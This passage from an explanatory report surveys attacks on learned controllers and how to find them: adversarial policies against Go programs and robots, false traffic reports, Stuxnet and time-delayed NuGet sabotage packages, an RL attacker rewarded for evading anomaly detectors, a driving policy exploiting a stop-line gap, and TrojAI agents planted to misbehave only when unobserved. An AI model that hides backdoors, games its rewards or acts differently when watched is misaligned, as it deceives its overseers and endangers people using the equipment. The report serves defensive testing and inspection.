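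Other adversarial policies have followed the same pattern. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks in settings with several parties and reports that the protection victims gained from retraining collapsed when the attackers retrained under changed conditions.

### Is the way the agents learned to blame?

The weakness persisted in a vision transformer, a very different network, so the original network's design does not explain it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose a mistake, because its opponent makes the same mistake. They could not exclude a more general problem with deep learning.

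Self-play also works best when a player who beats strong opponents will beat weaker ones too. The cyclic adversary breaks this pattern because it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, but loses to amateurs itself.

If self-play is the main cause, we can infer little from the Go results about a controller for a distillation column, which has no opponent to practise against. That controller could still have a similar gap, because it too has learned only from situations that came up in training. But unfamiliar situations don't always cause failure. In the runner and sumo games, the victims lost to behaviour that an attacker had searched for, while opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

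### Do equipment controllers learn in the same way?

Robot controllers closely resemble game-playing AI. *ASGARD* (2026), which concerns attacks on drones, describes learned policies as a leading approach to robotic control. According to *AgilePE* (2026), self-play has become the dominant method for competitive drone tasks, though simple versions can cycle through strategies, each beating the last but losing to an older one. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports races between learned policies in simulation and on real drones.

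Some driving research also uses self-play. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to run one on a real car. Many copies of the policy drove in the same simulated streets, with different rewards to make some careful and others reckless. The researchers trained with PPO, as Gleave and colleagues had for their adversarial policies.

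One of these policies developed a flaw without any attacker. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the others came from a difference between the training simulator's rules and the test's rules.

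Go is a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a perfect player would have no weakness to exploit. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play have been in zero-sum games, whereas drivers share an interest in avoiding crashes. Gleave and colleagues point out that even an ideal policy may be exploitable when a game is not zero-sum. A careful driver, for example, has to rely on other people to stay in their lanes. A successful attack on a driving policy is therefore not always evidence that the policy learned badly.

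Controlling a process plant is much less like playing Go. Plants' learned controllers usually train on a simulated process, as *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) notes, and they have no opponent. Yokogawa's controllers also use a kernel method instead of a deep network.

The number of readings a controller receives may also affect its vulnerability. Gleave and colleagues found that humanoid victims were more vulnerable than simpler four-legged ones, which observed fewer numbers describing their opponent. This suggests that a controller with a camera is more vulnerable than one with six sensors, although an attack can succeed with only a few readings, as the traffic-signal experiment below shows.

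### What an opponent can do and a plant attacker cannot

A Go opponent makes half the moves and can place a stone on any legal point. The stone stays exactly there, and losing a game has no consequences. By contrast, an attacker at a plant may be able to reach only one sensor. Noise changes the effect of each attempt, stable control loops correct many disturbances, and a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

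Practising on real equipment would be a particular problem for an attacker. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversarial policy for 20 million steps, which would take more than 15 months at the water-tank rig's two seconds per step. The attacker would have to practise in a simulator instead, and an attack that works there might fail on the real plant.

Equipment also has parts that the attacker may not have fooled. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues tested printed patches against three driving systems in the CARLA simulator. All three used machine learning, though not necessarily reinforcement learning. A patch on the road made all three stop. Patches meant to steer a car out of its lane changed the network's planned path, but at first no car left its lane.

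In two of the systems, a rule compared the planned direction with the next GPS point on the route and replaced the plan if the difference was too large. When the researchers switched off this rule, the steering attack worked on one system, where the rule alone had made steering attacks impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town. The other system stayed on course, probably because of its PID controller. The rule did not prevent the unwanted stops, since a stopped car has not left its route.

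Other differences favour the attacker. A Go program that loses can start a new game, but a vehicle or reactor can enter a state from which it cannot recover. Go programs also train against opponents who are trying to win, whereas the designers of a valve controller may have prepared it only for worn pumps and noisy sensors. The controller might therefore have weaknesses that even a modest search would find.

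Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. This is sensible, but an attack developed against the frozen policy will keep working until the next update. An attacker who can buy the product can also practise on it privately. Such attacks are a greater concern for cars, where thousands may run the same software, than for plants where each site has a model trained on its own records.

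Defeats of game-playing AI show that a system can perform far above human level in ordinary use and still have a weakness that an amateur wouldn't have, and that training it on examples of a known attack can leave it vulnerable to close variations. A year of good results therefore doesn't prove that a controller has no such weakness. But researchers looked for these failures deliberately, so the results don't show how common similar ones are in equipment. They also don't show how much work it would take to find one or how much damage it would do. Only tests on vehicles, robots and plants can answer those questions.

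### Attacks on simulated traffic

The clearest recent measurements come from traffic signals. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a real junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, a PPO controller chose which lanes got a green light, based on the queues and waiting times that vehicles reported by radio. The attacker could add fake vehicles to the reports from the two lanes on one side of the junction, but could not remove real ones or alter reports from the other sides.

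The attacker watched those two lanes and the signals, then trained a copy of the controller to work out which false reports to send. The researchers compared this with two methods that needed no knowledge of the controller:

| False reports | Average wait, up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 false vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random number | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
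| Number calculated from the copy | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

Always reporting the longest possible queue worked at least as well as the calculated attack. In a separate test with up to 10 false vehicles per lane, an attacker with full access to the controller's network did hardly any better than one with only the copy. The main weakness was that the controller accepted false reports, and a conventional controller that gives more green time to longer queues could do the same. These results don't support the claim that such failures come from the way the policy learned.

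The harm was also limited. Even under the calculated attack, the average wait was shorter than the 38.9 seconds under fixed signal timings. The controller could choose only combinations of green lights that keep vehicles out of each other's paths, so false reports could cause long queues but not give crossing traffic a green light at the same time. The attacker's own side of the junction was hardly affected, while waits on the other three sides rose from about 3 to 15 seconds, which could make the attack attractive to a selfish driver. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) describes an earlier version of this idea, in which a group of vehicles sent false data to shorten their own journeys.

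Attacks on simulated cars can cause more serious harm. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the closest driving equivalent of the humanoid experiments. It successfully trained the surrounding cars to make a learned driving policy perform badly. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, first trained a model to imitate successful attacks, then used it to guide the training of a new attacker, which caused collisions more often than earlier methods did.

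Actuators are vulnerable in simulation too. *ASGARD* cites earlier experiments that reduced a learned agent's performance by altering its actions, either independently at each step or according to a plan covering several steps. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that were designed to avoid detection and tested on simulated vehicles. It also criticises an existing defence that learned from one trained attacker, because nobody had tested it against different attacks. The Go defences failed when they faced attacks different from those they had been trained on.

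The evidence for industrial processes is less direct. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) feeds false observations to an agent in a power system to alter electrical loads. Neither this paper nor the traffic research shows how a distillation column would respond, since a column reacts slowly and usually has separate safety instruments.

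### Attacks on real robots

Hardware tests are rarer. Fan, Jiang and colleagues' tests of their observation attack, described earlier, included a physical mobile robot, and researchers have triggered backdoors in small robots such as the TurtleBot3 used by Huang, Ye and colleagues. The most detailed test of an unmodified controller involved ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a walking policy that rarely failed in normal use and had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in tunnels and caves.

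The researchers trained an attacker in simulation to make the robot fall. The attacker could alter the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading by up to 3° and send it misleading speed and turning commands. The researchers limited how fast these values could change, to keep them realistic. The attack made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. When they reduced the maximum error to 2°, the robot stayed up in both.

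Altering the orientation or the commands alone did not make the robot fall. In simulation, pushing its feet alone also failed, but combining any two of the three made it fall. *Keep on Going* (2025), a later study of humanoid robots, similarly argues that combined attacks on observations and actions give a fuller picture of a controller's weaknesses.

The attacker needs deep access to the robot's software, because the attack changes the orientation estimate and commands 50 times a second. The result is still worrying because the robot's own estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° in normal indoor walking. Ordinary errors and commands might therefore cause a fall without an attacker, though only if they happened in a particular order.

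People found it hard to produce such a sequence. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a simpler simulated robot with a joystick. Only three succeeded, and their attacks took an average of 4 to 11.5 seconds. A trained attacker with similar limits took 1.4 seconds. In Go, by contrast, a person can learn the cyclic attack and repeat it by hand.

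The attack that most resembled a trap in these experiments occurred in simulation, on stairs. The attacker turned the robot and guided it to the edge of a step before making it fall. On flat ground, it attacked at once. It had learned to move the robot into a more dangerous state before causing harm, although it interfered throughout.

Retraining worked better on the robot than it had in Go. The researchers exposed the policy to the attacker in 5% of its training runs, then trained a new attacker against the result. The new attacker failed in simulation and on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the policy followed speed commands about as well as before. The researchers made far fewer attempts to break this defence than Tseng and colleagues made against KataGo. The robot's attacker could also introduce only small errors of a few known kinds, while a Go opponent can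 make any legal move, so there may have been fewer attacks left to find.

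## Would a real attacker use such a method?

Attackers have already built delays into industrial sabotage. Stuxnet and a group of software packages exposed in 2025 both relied on ordinary malicious code and did not need a learned controller. An attacker who can plant such code has little reason to fool a neural network as well. Fooling the network is harder, and it makes sense mainly for someone who cannot get into the equipment's software but can influence the equipment's surroundings or the network's training.

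### Slow damage at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, and became public in 2010. It infected the plant's Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run machinery. Occasionally it made the centrifuges spin too fast or too slowly, then left them alone for weeks. The operators' screens kept showing normal values, so the breakdowns could pass for poor manufacturing. Outside analysts estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges failed.

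Stuxnet's concealment did not last, because security researchers who obtained copies could take the code apart and work out what it was for. Many experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

### Sabotage packages with a timer

*9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, November 2025) describes nine sabotaged packages on NuGet, a public library that programmers use to avoid writing common functions themselves. Someone had published the packages under one alias in 2023 and 2024, and NuGet had recorded 9,488 downloads of them. The packages did what they advertised, and the sabotage took up only about 20 lines among thousands.

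The database packages behave normally until a set date. After that, each query has a 20% chance of shutting down the program. The earliest date is 8 August 2027, so any copies still in use have not activated yet.

Sharp7Extend, the package aimed at industry, imitates the name of a legitimate library for communicating with Siemens PLCs and includes a full working copy of it. One part of the sabotage starts immediately and shuts the program down at random. The other waits until the program has been running for 30 to 90 minutes, long enough to pass a quick installation test. After that, about 80% of the values the program tries to write to the PLC never arrive, although the program reports success. An operator could lower a set-point and see no error while the machine kept running at the old value.

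The two parts probably interfere with each other. Pandya estimates that a program making ten operations a minute would crash after about 30 seconds. Each restart resets the delay, so that program would almost never run long enough to reach the second part. The silent failures would matter mainly in software that rarely triggered the shutdowns.

Sharp7Extend is evidence of an attempt, since neither Pandya nor Siemens named a plant it had damaged. Siemens said the packages seemed relevant only to "yet unknown" software from other companies, and that the PLCs' own software was unaffected. According to Siemens' *On the Malicious NuGet Packages Containing Logic Bombs* (2025), the publisher last updated Sharp7Extend in August 2024, almost 15 months before Pandya's report.

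Pandya argues that the long delays make attribution nearly impossible, because the developers who installed a package in 2024 may have changed jobs by the time it activates. This helps the attacker, but the delay also gave defenders time, and Pandya's company, Socket, found the database packages 21 months before the first activation date. Pandya also found Chinese-language comments in the code, which may point to the author, though anyone could have added them as a false clue.

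### An attacker that learns

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, used reinforcement learning to train the attacker. Their testbed mixes liquids, with two tanks feeding a third according to a recipe, though they present the work as relevant to water treatment. The defence includes neural networks that look for unusual activity, and the researchers tested five types. A Siemens PLC runs the process with ordinary PID control, so the controller, unlike the attacker and these detectors, had not learned its behaviour.

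The attacker consists of two policies that work together. One chooses when to interfere and for how long, and the other chooses which messages between the PLC and its valves and sensors to delay. In training they received this reward:

R = αD + β(1 − C)

D measures the disturbance to the process, C measures how easily a detector could identify it, and α and β set the balance between the two. The researchers trained the policies in a simulator before running them on the real equipment.

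Pasikhani and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the network that connects the PLC to the machinery. This is a demanding assumption, and an attacker with that access could often do more damage by sending false commands. The attack in the experiments only delayed messages and did not change their contents.

The researchers compared a cautious and an aggressive version with simpler attacks that involved no learning:

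| Attack | Change in output | Change in actuator movements | Share of attack periods detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delays | −1.9% | +3.2% | 47% |
| Fixed rule designed to cause wear | −7.8% | +15.0% | 58% |
| Learned, cautious | −4.1% | +7.9% | 18% |
| Learned, aggressive | −9.8% | +17.1% | 36% |

The fixed rule caused almost twice as many extra movements as the cautious policy, so learning mainly helped conceal the attack. The cautious attack also raised the share of defective product by 0.8 percentage points and moved the process about 3% away from its set-points, compared with 9% for the aggressive attack.

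These effects are modest. Pasikhani and colleagues counted movements as a stand-in for wear and did not run any valve until it broke. If a valve fails after a fixed number of movements, making 7.9% more movements shortens its life by 1 − 1/1.079, or 7.3%. Under a continuous attack, a valve that should have lasted ten years would fail about nine months early. Because the interference must continue until the valve fails, this attack is more like Stuxnet than like a single false observation.

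The detection rates are less reliable than they appear in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, the detectors caught about 70% of the cautious attack when the attacker knew nothing about them, though roughly half of all alarms were false. They caught 28% to 37% when the attacker had partial knowledge and 0.1% or less when it had full knowledge. Those figures do not average to 18%, and another table gives 6.3%. One appendix table still contains citation tags left by a chatbot, which suggests nobody checked it carefully.

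The attack may also be easier to detect than the neural networks' results suggest. In one recording, the gaps between messages were mostly under 0.04 seconds in normal operation but reached 0.12 seconds during an attack, and a simple timer could flag the longer gaps. The researchers did not test detectors that check whether readings obey known physical rules.

### What attackers were doing in 2026

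Most intruders use much simpler methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with intruders exploiting public-facing applications or remote services, sending deceptive messages, or misusing valid accounts, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

Industrial equipment is often exposed in similar ways. In December 2025, the NSA (2025) and its partner agencies warned that pro-Russian groups were reaching industrial control devices through poorly secured remote-desktop connections. Some of these attacks caused physical damage (Virginia Department of Health, *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, 2025). In July 2026, US agencies updated *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across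 US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) with advice on finding malicious changes in reusable code modules. An altered module could cause delayed harm as easily as immediate harm, without any machine learning.

AI is making this ordinary work easier. In August, *AI-fueled attacks pose 'active threat' to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* (Starks, 2026) reported that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs, possibly for the first time. TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI generated malware* reported that, according to the agencies' advisory, the scripts greatly reduced the skill and time an attacker needed.

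Three agencies issued broader warnings in November and December:

- On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a tool that lets people with little technical skill direct AI agents to break into networks. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the targets included energy and manufacturing, as NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports.
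- The NCSC reported a rise in attacks with such tools since September. It stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.
- On 30 November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that these tools increased speed and scale but did not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they targeted, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports.

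The FBI said on 5 December that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI's advice focused on online applications, cloud services and systems that customers or suppliers can reach.

The accounts by NDTV Profit, UA.News and MeriTalk do not mention learned controllers. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports the NCSC as saying that using AI within critical infrastructure gives attackers more to exploit, but this was a general remark about AI in places such as hospitals and power stations. The warnings are good evidence that more people can break into networks quickly, but not that anyone is manipulating learned policies. Easier break-ins also make conventional attacks more attractive,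 although the same AI tools might eventually reduce the work of building a simulator and training an attack on a policy.

Some attacks on learned controllers would probably be missing from incident reports. To recognise an attack, investigators would need the observations the controller received and the exact version of its policy, and would have to rule out an ordinary fault. They may never look for an attack if the only symptom is a valve that wears out early.

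### Comparing the two routes

An attacker who wants delayed damage can either compromise ordinary software and commands or manipulate a learned policy. The comparison below is inferred from the incidents and experiments described so far, not measured.

| | Ordinary software or commands | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A way into the network, the device or its software supply | Influence over the surroundings, a sensor or something used in training |
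| Knowledge | How the equipment and its control software work | The same, plus how the policy responds, which usually takes a copy or simulator to find out |
| Reliability | Fairly high, because the code can issue or block a command itself | Lower, because conditions at the site may differ from those in practice |
| Timing | A date, a counter or a remote command | Good if the attacker controls a backdoor's trigger, poor after one false observation |
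| Risk of attribution | Code, accounts and network logs may survive | One false reading may leave little trace, but a supplier or a physical trigger can be traced |

The ordinary route's clearest advantage is timing. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*, CISA says that intruders are already inside critical systems, ready to disable industrial equipment if a wider conflict begins. They can choose the moment by waiting to send the command. No published time-bomb experiment has given an attacker that much control over timing.

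A learned controller changes this calculation little for an attacker already inside a plant. Where learned models and PID loops run on the same field controller, as they reportedly do in Yokogawa's newest system, an intruder who could change the controller's settings could interfere with either. Separate safety instruments might stop the damage in both cases.

Motive also limits who would choose hidden, delayed damage. A criminal who wants a ransom needs the victim to know about the attack, and an activist usually wants publicity. Slow sabotage suits a state, or perhaps an insider with a grudge. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that, according to NCSC chief executive Richard Horne, states were probably linked to about 75% of more than 200 incidents affecting critical UK infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. But states also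 have the resources to break in by ordinary means.

### When the learned policy is the better target

An attacker with no network access may still be able to influence what a controller observes, for example by placing a patch on the road or braking rhythmically. This is easiest on public roads and hardest inside a fenced plant, where outsiders can rarely reach anything the sensors measure.

The attack can also be worth the extra effort when many vehicles share a policy, because an attack developed on one may work on the others. Planting ordinary code in the whole fleet would usually require breaking into the manufacturer or its update system. A shared policy also helps the manufacturer, which can compare crashes across the fleet and send every vehicle a new policy.

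Suppliers of models, data or simulators have the best opportunity to carry out such an attack. The NuGet packages show that someone was willing to publish useful, working software to get sabotage into other people's systems, and a free simulator or a ready-trained policy could spread in the same way. The Daze attack required control of only the simulator. Socket was able to identify the sabotage in Sharp7Extend from its code, but a backdoor in a network's weights could not be identified that way.

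A supplier who delivers complete programs could hide ordinary malicious code in them, which would take less work than a backdoor in the policy and give more predictable results. A backdoor in the policy is most useful when the customer inspects the code carefully, or accepts only weights or data from outside. The supplier risks being traced, because its name is on the contract. Someone who secretly alters a supplier's records avoids that risk, and the supplier may be blamed instead.

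## Can testing or inspection find a trap before use?

Testing and inspection can find some traps, but neither can show that a learned controller is free of them. Testers run the controller and look for failures, while inspectors examine the policy for signs of tampering. Time-bomb attacks need no tampering, so only a test can expose a weakness to them. An inspector may find a backdoor even if no test presents its trigger.

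### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of trials. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

To show that a controller fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure. On the water rig, where a trial lasts 400 seconds, that would take 38 years. Testing in a simulator is much faster, but the result depends on how well the simulator matches the equipment.

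Tests on real equipment are usually far smaller. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), cost, time and safety limit early flight tests of collision avoidance systems to a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft always stay safely apart. A later evaluation of one system, ACAS Xa, took nine months of flying across the United States.

The 3/n rule also assumes that conditions in use resemble those in the tests, and an attacker can choose conditions that don't. Suppose a controller receives a 32-bit input, and one of the 2³² possible patterns is a trigger. A million random tests have about a 0.023% chance of including it. If the tests find no failures, the testers can correctly conclude that random inputs cause failure less than three times in a million, but an attacker who knows the pattern can still cause a failure every time by supplying it.

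In this small case, testers could run the network without simulating the equipment and try every pattern. At a million evaluations a second, this would take 72 minutes. They would still have to recognise which outputs were harmful. The method also soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If a policy uses its last four inputs, the same computer would need about 10²⁵ years to try all 2¹²⁸ combinations.

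A policy could also use signs of a test as its cue to behave well. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to produce this behaviour in simple simulated worlds. TrojAI was a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The researchers gave agents a reason to misbehave only when unobserved. No agent learned to do so through ordinary training, but the researchers could easily plant the behaviour. A test for such a backdoor should therefore look as much like normal operation as possible.

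### Searching for failures on purpose

In falsification, a program searches for a scenario in which a system breaks a stated safety requirement. It scores each simulated run by how close the system came to breaking the requirement, then adjusts the conditions to bring the next run closer. This usually finds a violation in far fewer runs than random testing.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used a related method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa. ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. According to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), its advice comes from large tables of costs, which engineers calculate by dynamic programming. ACAS X is not a neural network, but dynamic programming is closely related to reinforcement learning, because both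 work backwards from later results to the value of earlier actions.

The search program controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no advice to follow. It received this score for each run:

score = (bonus for a near-collision, or else minus the closest distance) + Σ log p(xₜ)

Here xₜ is what the pilots did at step t, and p(xₜ) is how likely real pilots are to do it, based on radar records. The first part rewards the program for bringing the aircraft together, and the second rewards it for using actions that real pilots are likely to take. A near-collision meant two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

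The researchers also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in the same situations to find cases where only one of them failed.

| Search | Starting situations | Situations in which the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails but ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

When Lee and colleagues gave random simulation the same computing time as a directed search on the two-aircraft problem, it found no near-collisions. Random simulation can still measure how often failures happen, which a directed search cannot. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, ACAS X had a near-collision in about one of every 5,700.

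Some of the failures developed over time. In one, the system told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. The correction came too late. In several three-aircraft runs, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to fly at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

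A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The program found no way to cause a near-collision in the other 82 two-aircraft situations, but there may have been none to find, or the program may have missed it.

In security testing, testers should use the likelihood term only for things the attacker cannot control, such as the weather. For the attacker's own actions, they should replace it with a limit on what is physically possible. Lee and colleagues dismissed several failures as extremely rare because pilots don't normally turn and climb so aggressively, but an attacker flying one of the aircraft might.

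Also in 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind searched for failures in learned agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a humanoid body. Well-trained agents fail too rarely for a search program to learn from their failures, so the researchers used the failures of earlier, weaker versions to predict where the finished agent would fail. This method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. It would probably work less well for a backdoor, because the failures of a weaker version without the backdoor would not help predict the trigger.

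Testers can also train an adversary against the controller, as researchers did with KataGo and the ANYmal robot. One round of this may not be enough, because new adversaries beat each repaired Go program. More rounds take more computing, and Wu and colleagues note that training a network to resist attacks often takes a great deal of it.

### Making the search look for delayed harm

Most of these searches allow interference throughout a run and end soon after it. A search for traps should allow one early disturbance, then let the controller run normally for a long time. It also needs a score that rises when the equipment becomes harder to save, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. One possible score compares two runs that are identical apart from the disturbance:

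J = max over t ≥ t₀ + d of [ρ(s′ₜ) − ρ(sₜ)]

The disturbance happens at time t₀, and d is the shortest delay the testers care about. The state at time t is s′ₜ in the disturbed run and sₜ in the undisturbed run. Lee and colleagues' side-by-side simulations, which share the same random numbers, provide a model for comparing the runs, though they compared two systems rather than two inputs. The measure ρ(s) is the lowest achievable probability of failure from state s, which Fatemi and colleagues used to find dead ends.

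The choice of score can determine whether a test finds a trap. For the car with the wrong speed limit, comparing stopping distance with sensor range reveals the problem as soon as the car passes 22.4 m/s, even on an empty road, while counting collisions can reveal it only if an obstacle happens to appear.

Long runs take a lot of computation. The aircraft simulations lasted at most 50 steps, whereas an hour of driving at ten decisions a second takes 36,000, so the same number of simulated steps would cover only 1/720 as many runs. Testers can save some computation by ending a run once the disturbed and undisturbed versions have become identical, including the controller's memory and any slow wear, because the disturbance can no longer affect the rest of the run. In a stable loop this would end most runs early, although testers would have to treat a very small remaining difference as zero.

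The search method must also account for delayed harm. A search that evaluates only the next few steps, like the one in *BADControl* that found a single crash in 30 runs, will tend to miss any trap that makes the equipment look safer at first.

If a policy behaves normally until it sees an exact pattern, an input that nearly matches the pattern produces the same score as one that is completely wrong. A directed search then has no better chance of finding the trigger than random testing. Directed search is therefore much better at finding weaknesses that worsen gradually than at finding well-made backdoors.

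### Searching industrial controllers

In June 2026, Georgia Tech's *ICSFlux* described a tool that applies this kind of search to conventional industrial controllers. Burak Sahin and colleagues used it on 11 programmable logic controllers in six sectors, including water treatment, power and chemicals, and found 20 safety violations.

The tool is a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds a system many varied inputs to provoke a fault. Ordinary fuzzers try to run as much of the software's code as possible. Sahin and colleagues instead guided theirs by how close the physical process came to an unsafe limit, because two sensor readings can pass through the same code and still lead a reactor to different states. This roughly halved the number of possibilities to search.

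The tool used only commands that an operator is allowed to send. In a simulated chemical plant, a series of these commands pushed a stable reactor past its pressure limit until it exploded. Tighter limits on the commands did not always help, because the controller's reaction to many small adjustments could still make the pressure overshoot. As with a trap, each command looks harmless when the attacker sends it, but unlike in a time-bomb attack, the attacker keeps sending commands.

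The same approach should work on a learned controller, since the tool treats the controller as a black box. For a distillation column, the hardest part would be building a simulator that stays accurate near dangerous states, because the plant's records usually contain very little data about them.

### Inspecting a finished policy

An inspector usually receives a policy without the simulator or data that produced it. TrojAI tested inspection under these conditions. Its evaluators trained many clean and backdoored networks, gave some to competing research teams as labelled examples, and withheld others for testing. The teams' detectors then rated how likely each withheld network was to contain a backdoor.

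Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. In *weight analysis*, a detector compares statistics of a network's weights, such as their average, spread and largest values, with those of known clean and backdoored networks. It doesn't run the network. In *trigger inversion*, a detector uses the network's calculations to search for an input change that would make the network switch to a different output. If one small change has this effect in many situations, the network probably has a backdoor.

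Weight analysis and trigger inversion both worked well on the early reinforcement-learning tasks, in which an agent had to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. Results are given as ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One weight-analysis method scored 0.99 and 0.95 on two versions of the task and took 10 and 17 minutes to check all the policies. A trigger-inversion team scored 1.00 on both versions.

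The programme analysed three reinforcement-learning tasks in more detail:

| Task | Trigger | Backdoored behaviour | Detectors included | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a grid with scattered lava | Five lava squares in a cross | Enters the lava | 19 | 0.989 |
| Remember an object and find its match | Colours on walls passed earlier | Chooses the wrong object | 17 | 0.947 |
| Drive to a target | Nearby objects that flank or follow the vehicle | Drives at an obstacle | 8 | 0.950 |

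These averages include only detectors that reached a set standard, so a typical entry probably did worse.

The memory task is the closest of the three to a delayed trap. The agent passes the coloured walls, continues down a corridor and makes its choice when the trigger is no longer in view. Detectors did about as well on it as on the driving task, which suggests that a short delay does not hide a backdoor from inspection. However, the delay lasted only as long as the walk down the corridor, and the network had to keep the trigger in memory throughout.

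A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still misclassify a substantial number of policies. Reese and colleagues' breakdowns of the results imply that the detectors classified 87% of policies correctly in the memory task and 90% in the driving task. The errors include missed backdoors and false alarms. Twelve of the 17 detectors in the memory task misjudged the same policy.

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored policies and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If one policy in 1,000 has a backdoor, the detector will flag about 110 clean policies for every real backdoor it catches, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be genuine. The detector would be much more useful to someone who already had a good reason to suspect a particular supplier.

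Some alarms on clean policies may still point to a real problem. TrojAI found that networks can learn misleading shortcuts that work much like planted triggers, even without an attacker. An inspector may not be able to tell whether such a flaw was deliberate, but an operator would want to fix it either way.

### Why an operator may get worse results

The TrojAI teams had labelled examples of policies trained for the same task. An operator who buys one policy for one distillation column has nothing similar to compare it with. The operator could train a set of clean and backdoored policies in the plant's simulator, but a detector trained on them might recognise only the kinds of backdoor in that set. In later rounds, TrojAI gave teams fewer examples, in some cases only one clean network and one backdoored one. Most teams adapted their methods, though Reese and colleagues still consider detection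 with little data an open problem.

Small networks are generally easier to inspect because a backdoor in one requires bigger individual changes, while a backdoor in a large network can consist of many tiny ones. This should make controllers easier to inspect than language models, since controllers often have thousands of adjustable numbers and language models have billions. But a network larger than its task requires has spare capacity that can hide a backdoor. In the driving task, detectors classified 95% of the shallower networks correctly and 84% of the deeper ones.

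Good performance can also make inspection harder. In the driving task, inspection was 94% accurate for policies that reached the target less than 98.5% of the time and 84% accurate for more successful ones. An attacker who trains a policy carefully may therefore improve both its test results and its chances of passing inspection.

An inspector can also look at *activations*, the internal numbers that a network produces as it processes an input. TrojAI researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of backdoored language models to recognise when a backdoor was active. The best classifiers had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point. This is some evidence that delay makes a backdoor harder to recognise from its activations, although the study tested language models, not controllers. The researchers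 also knew the triggers, which an inspector would not.

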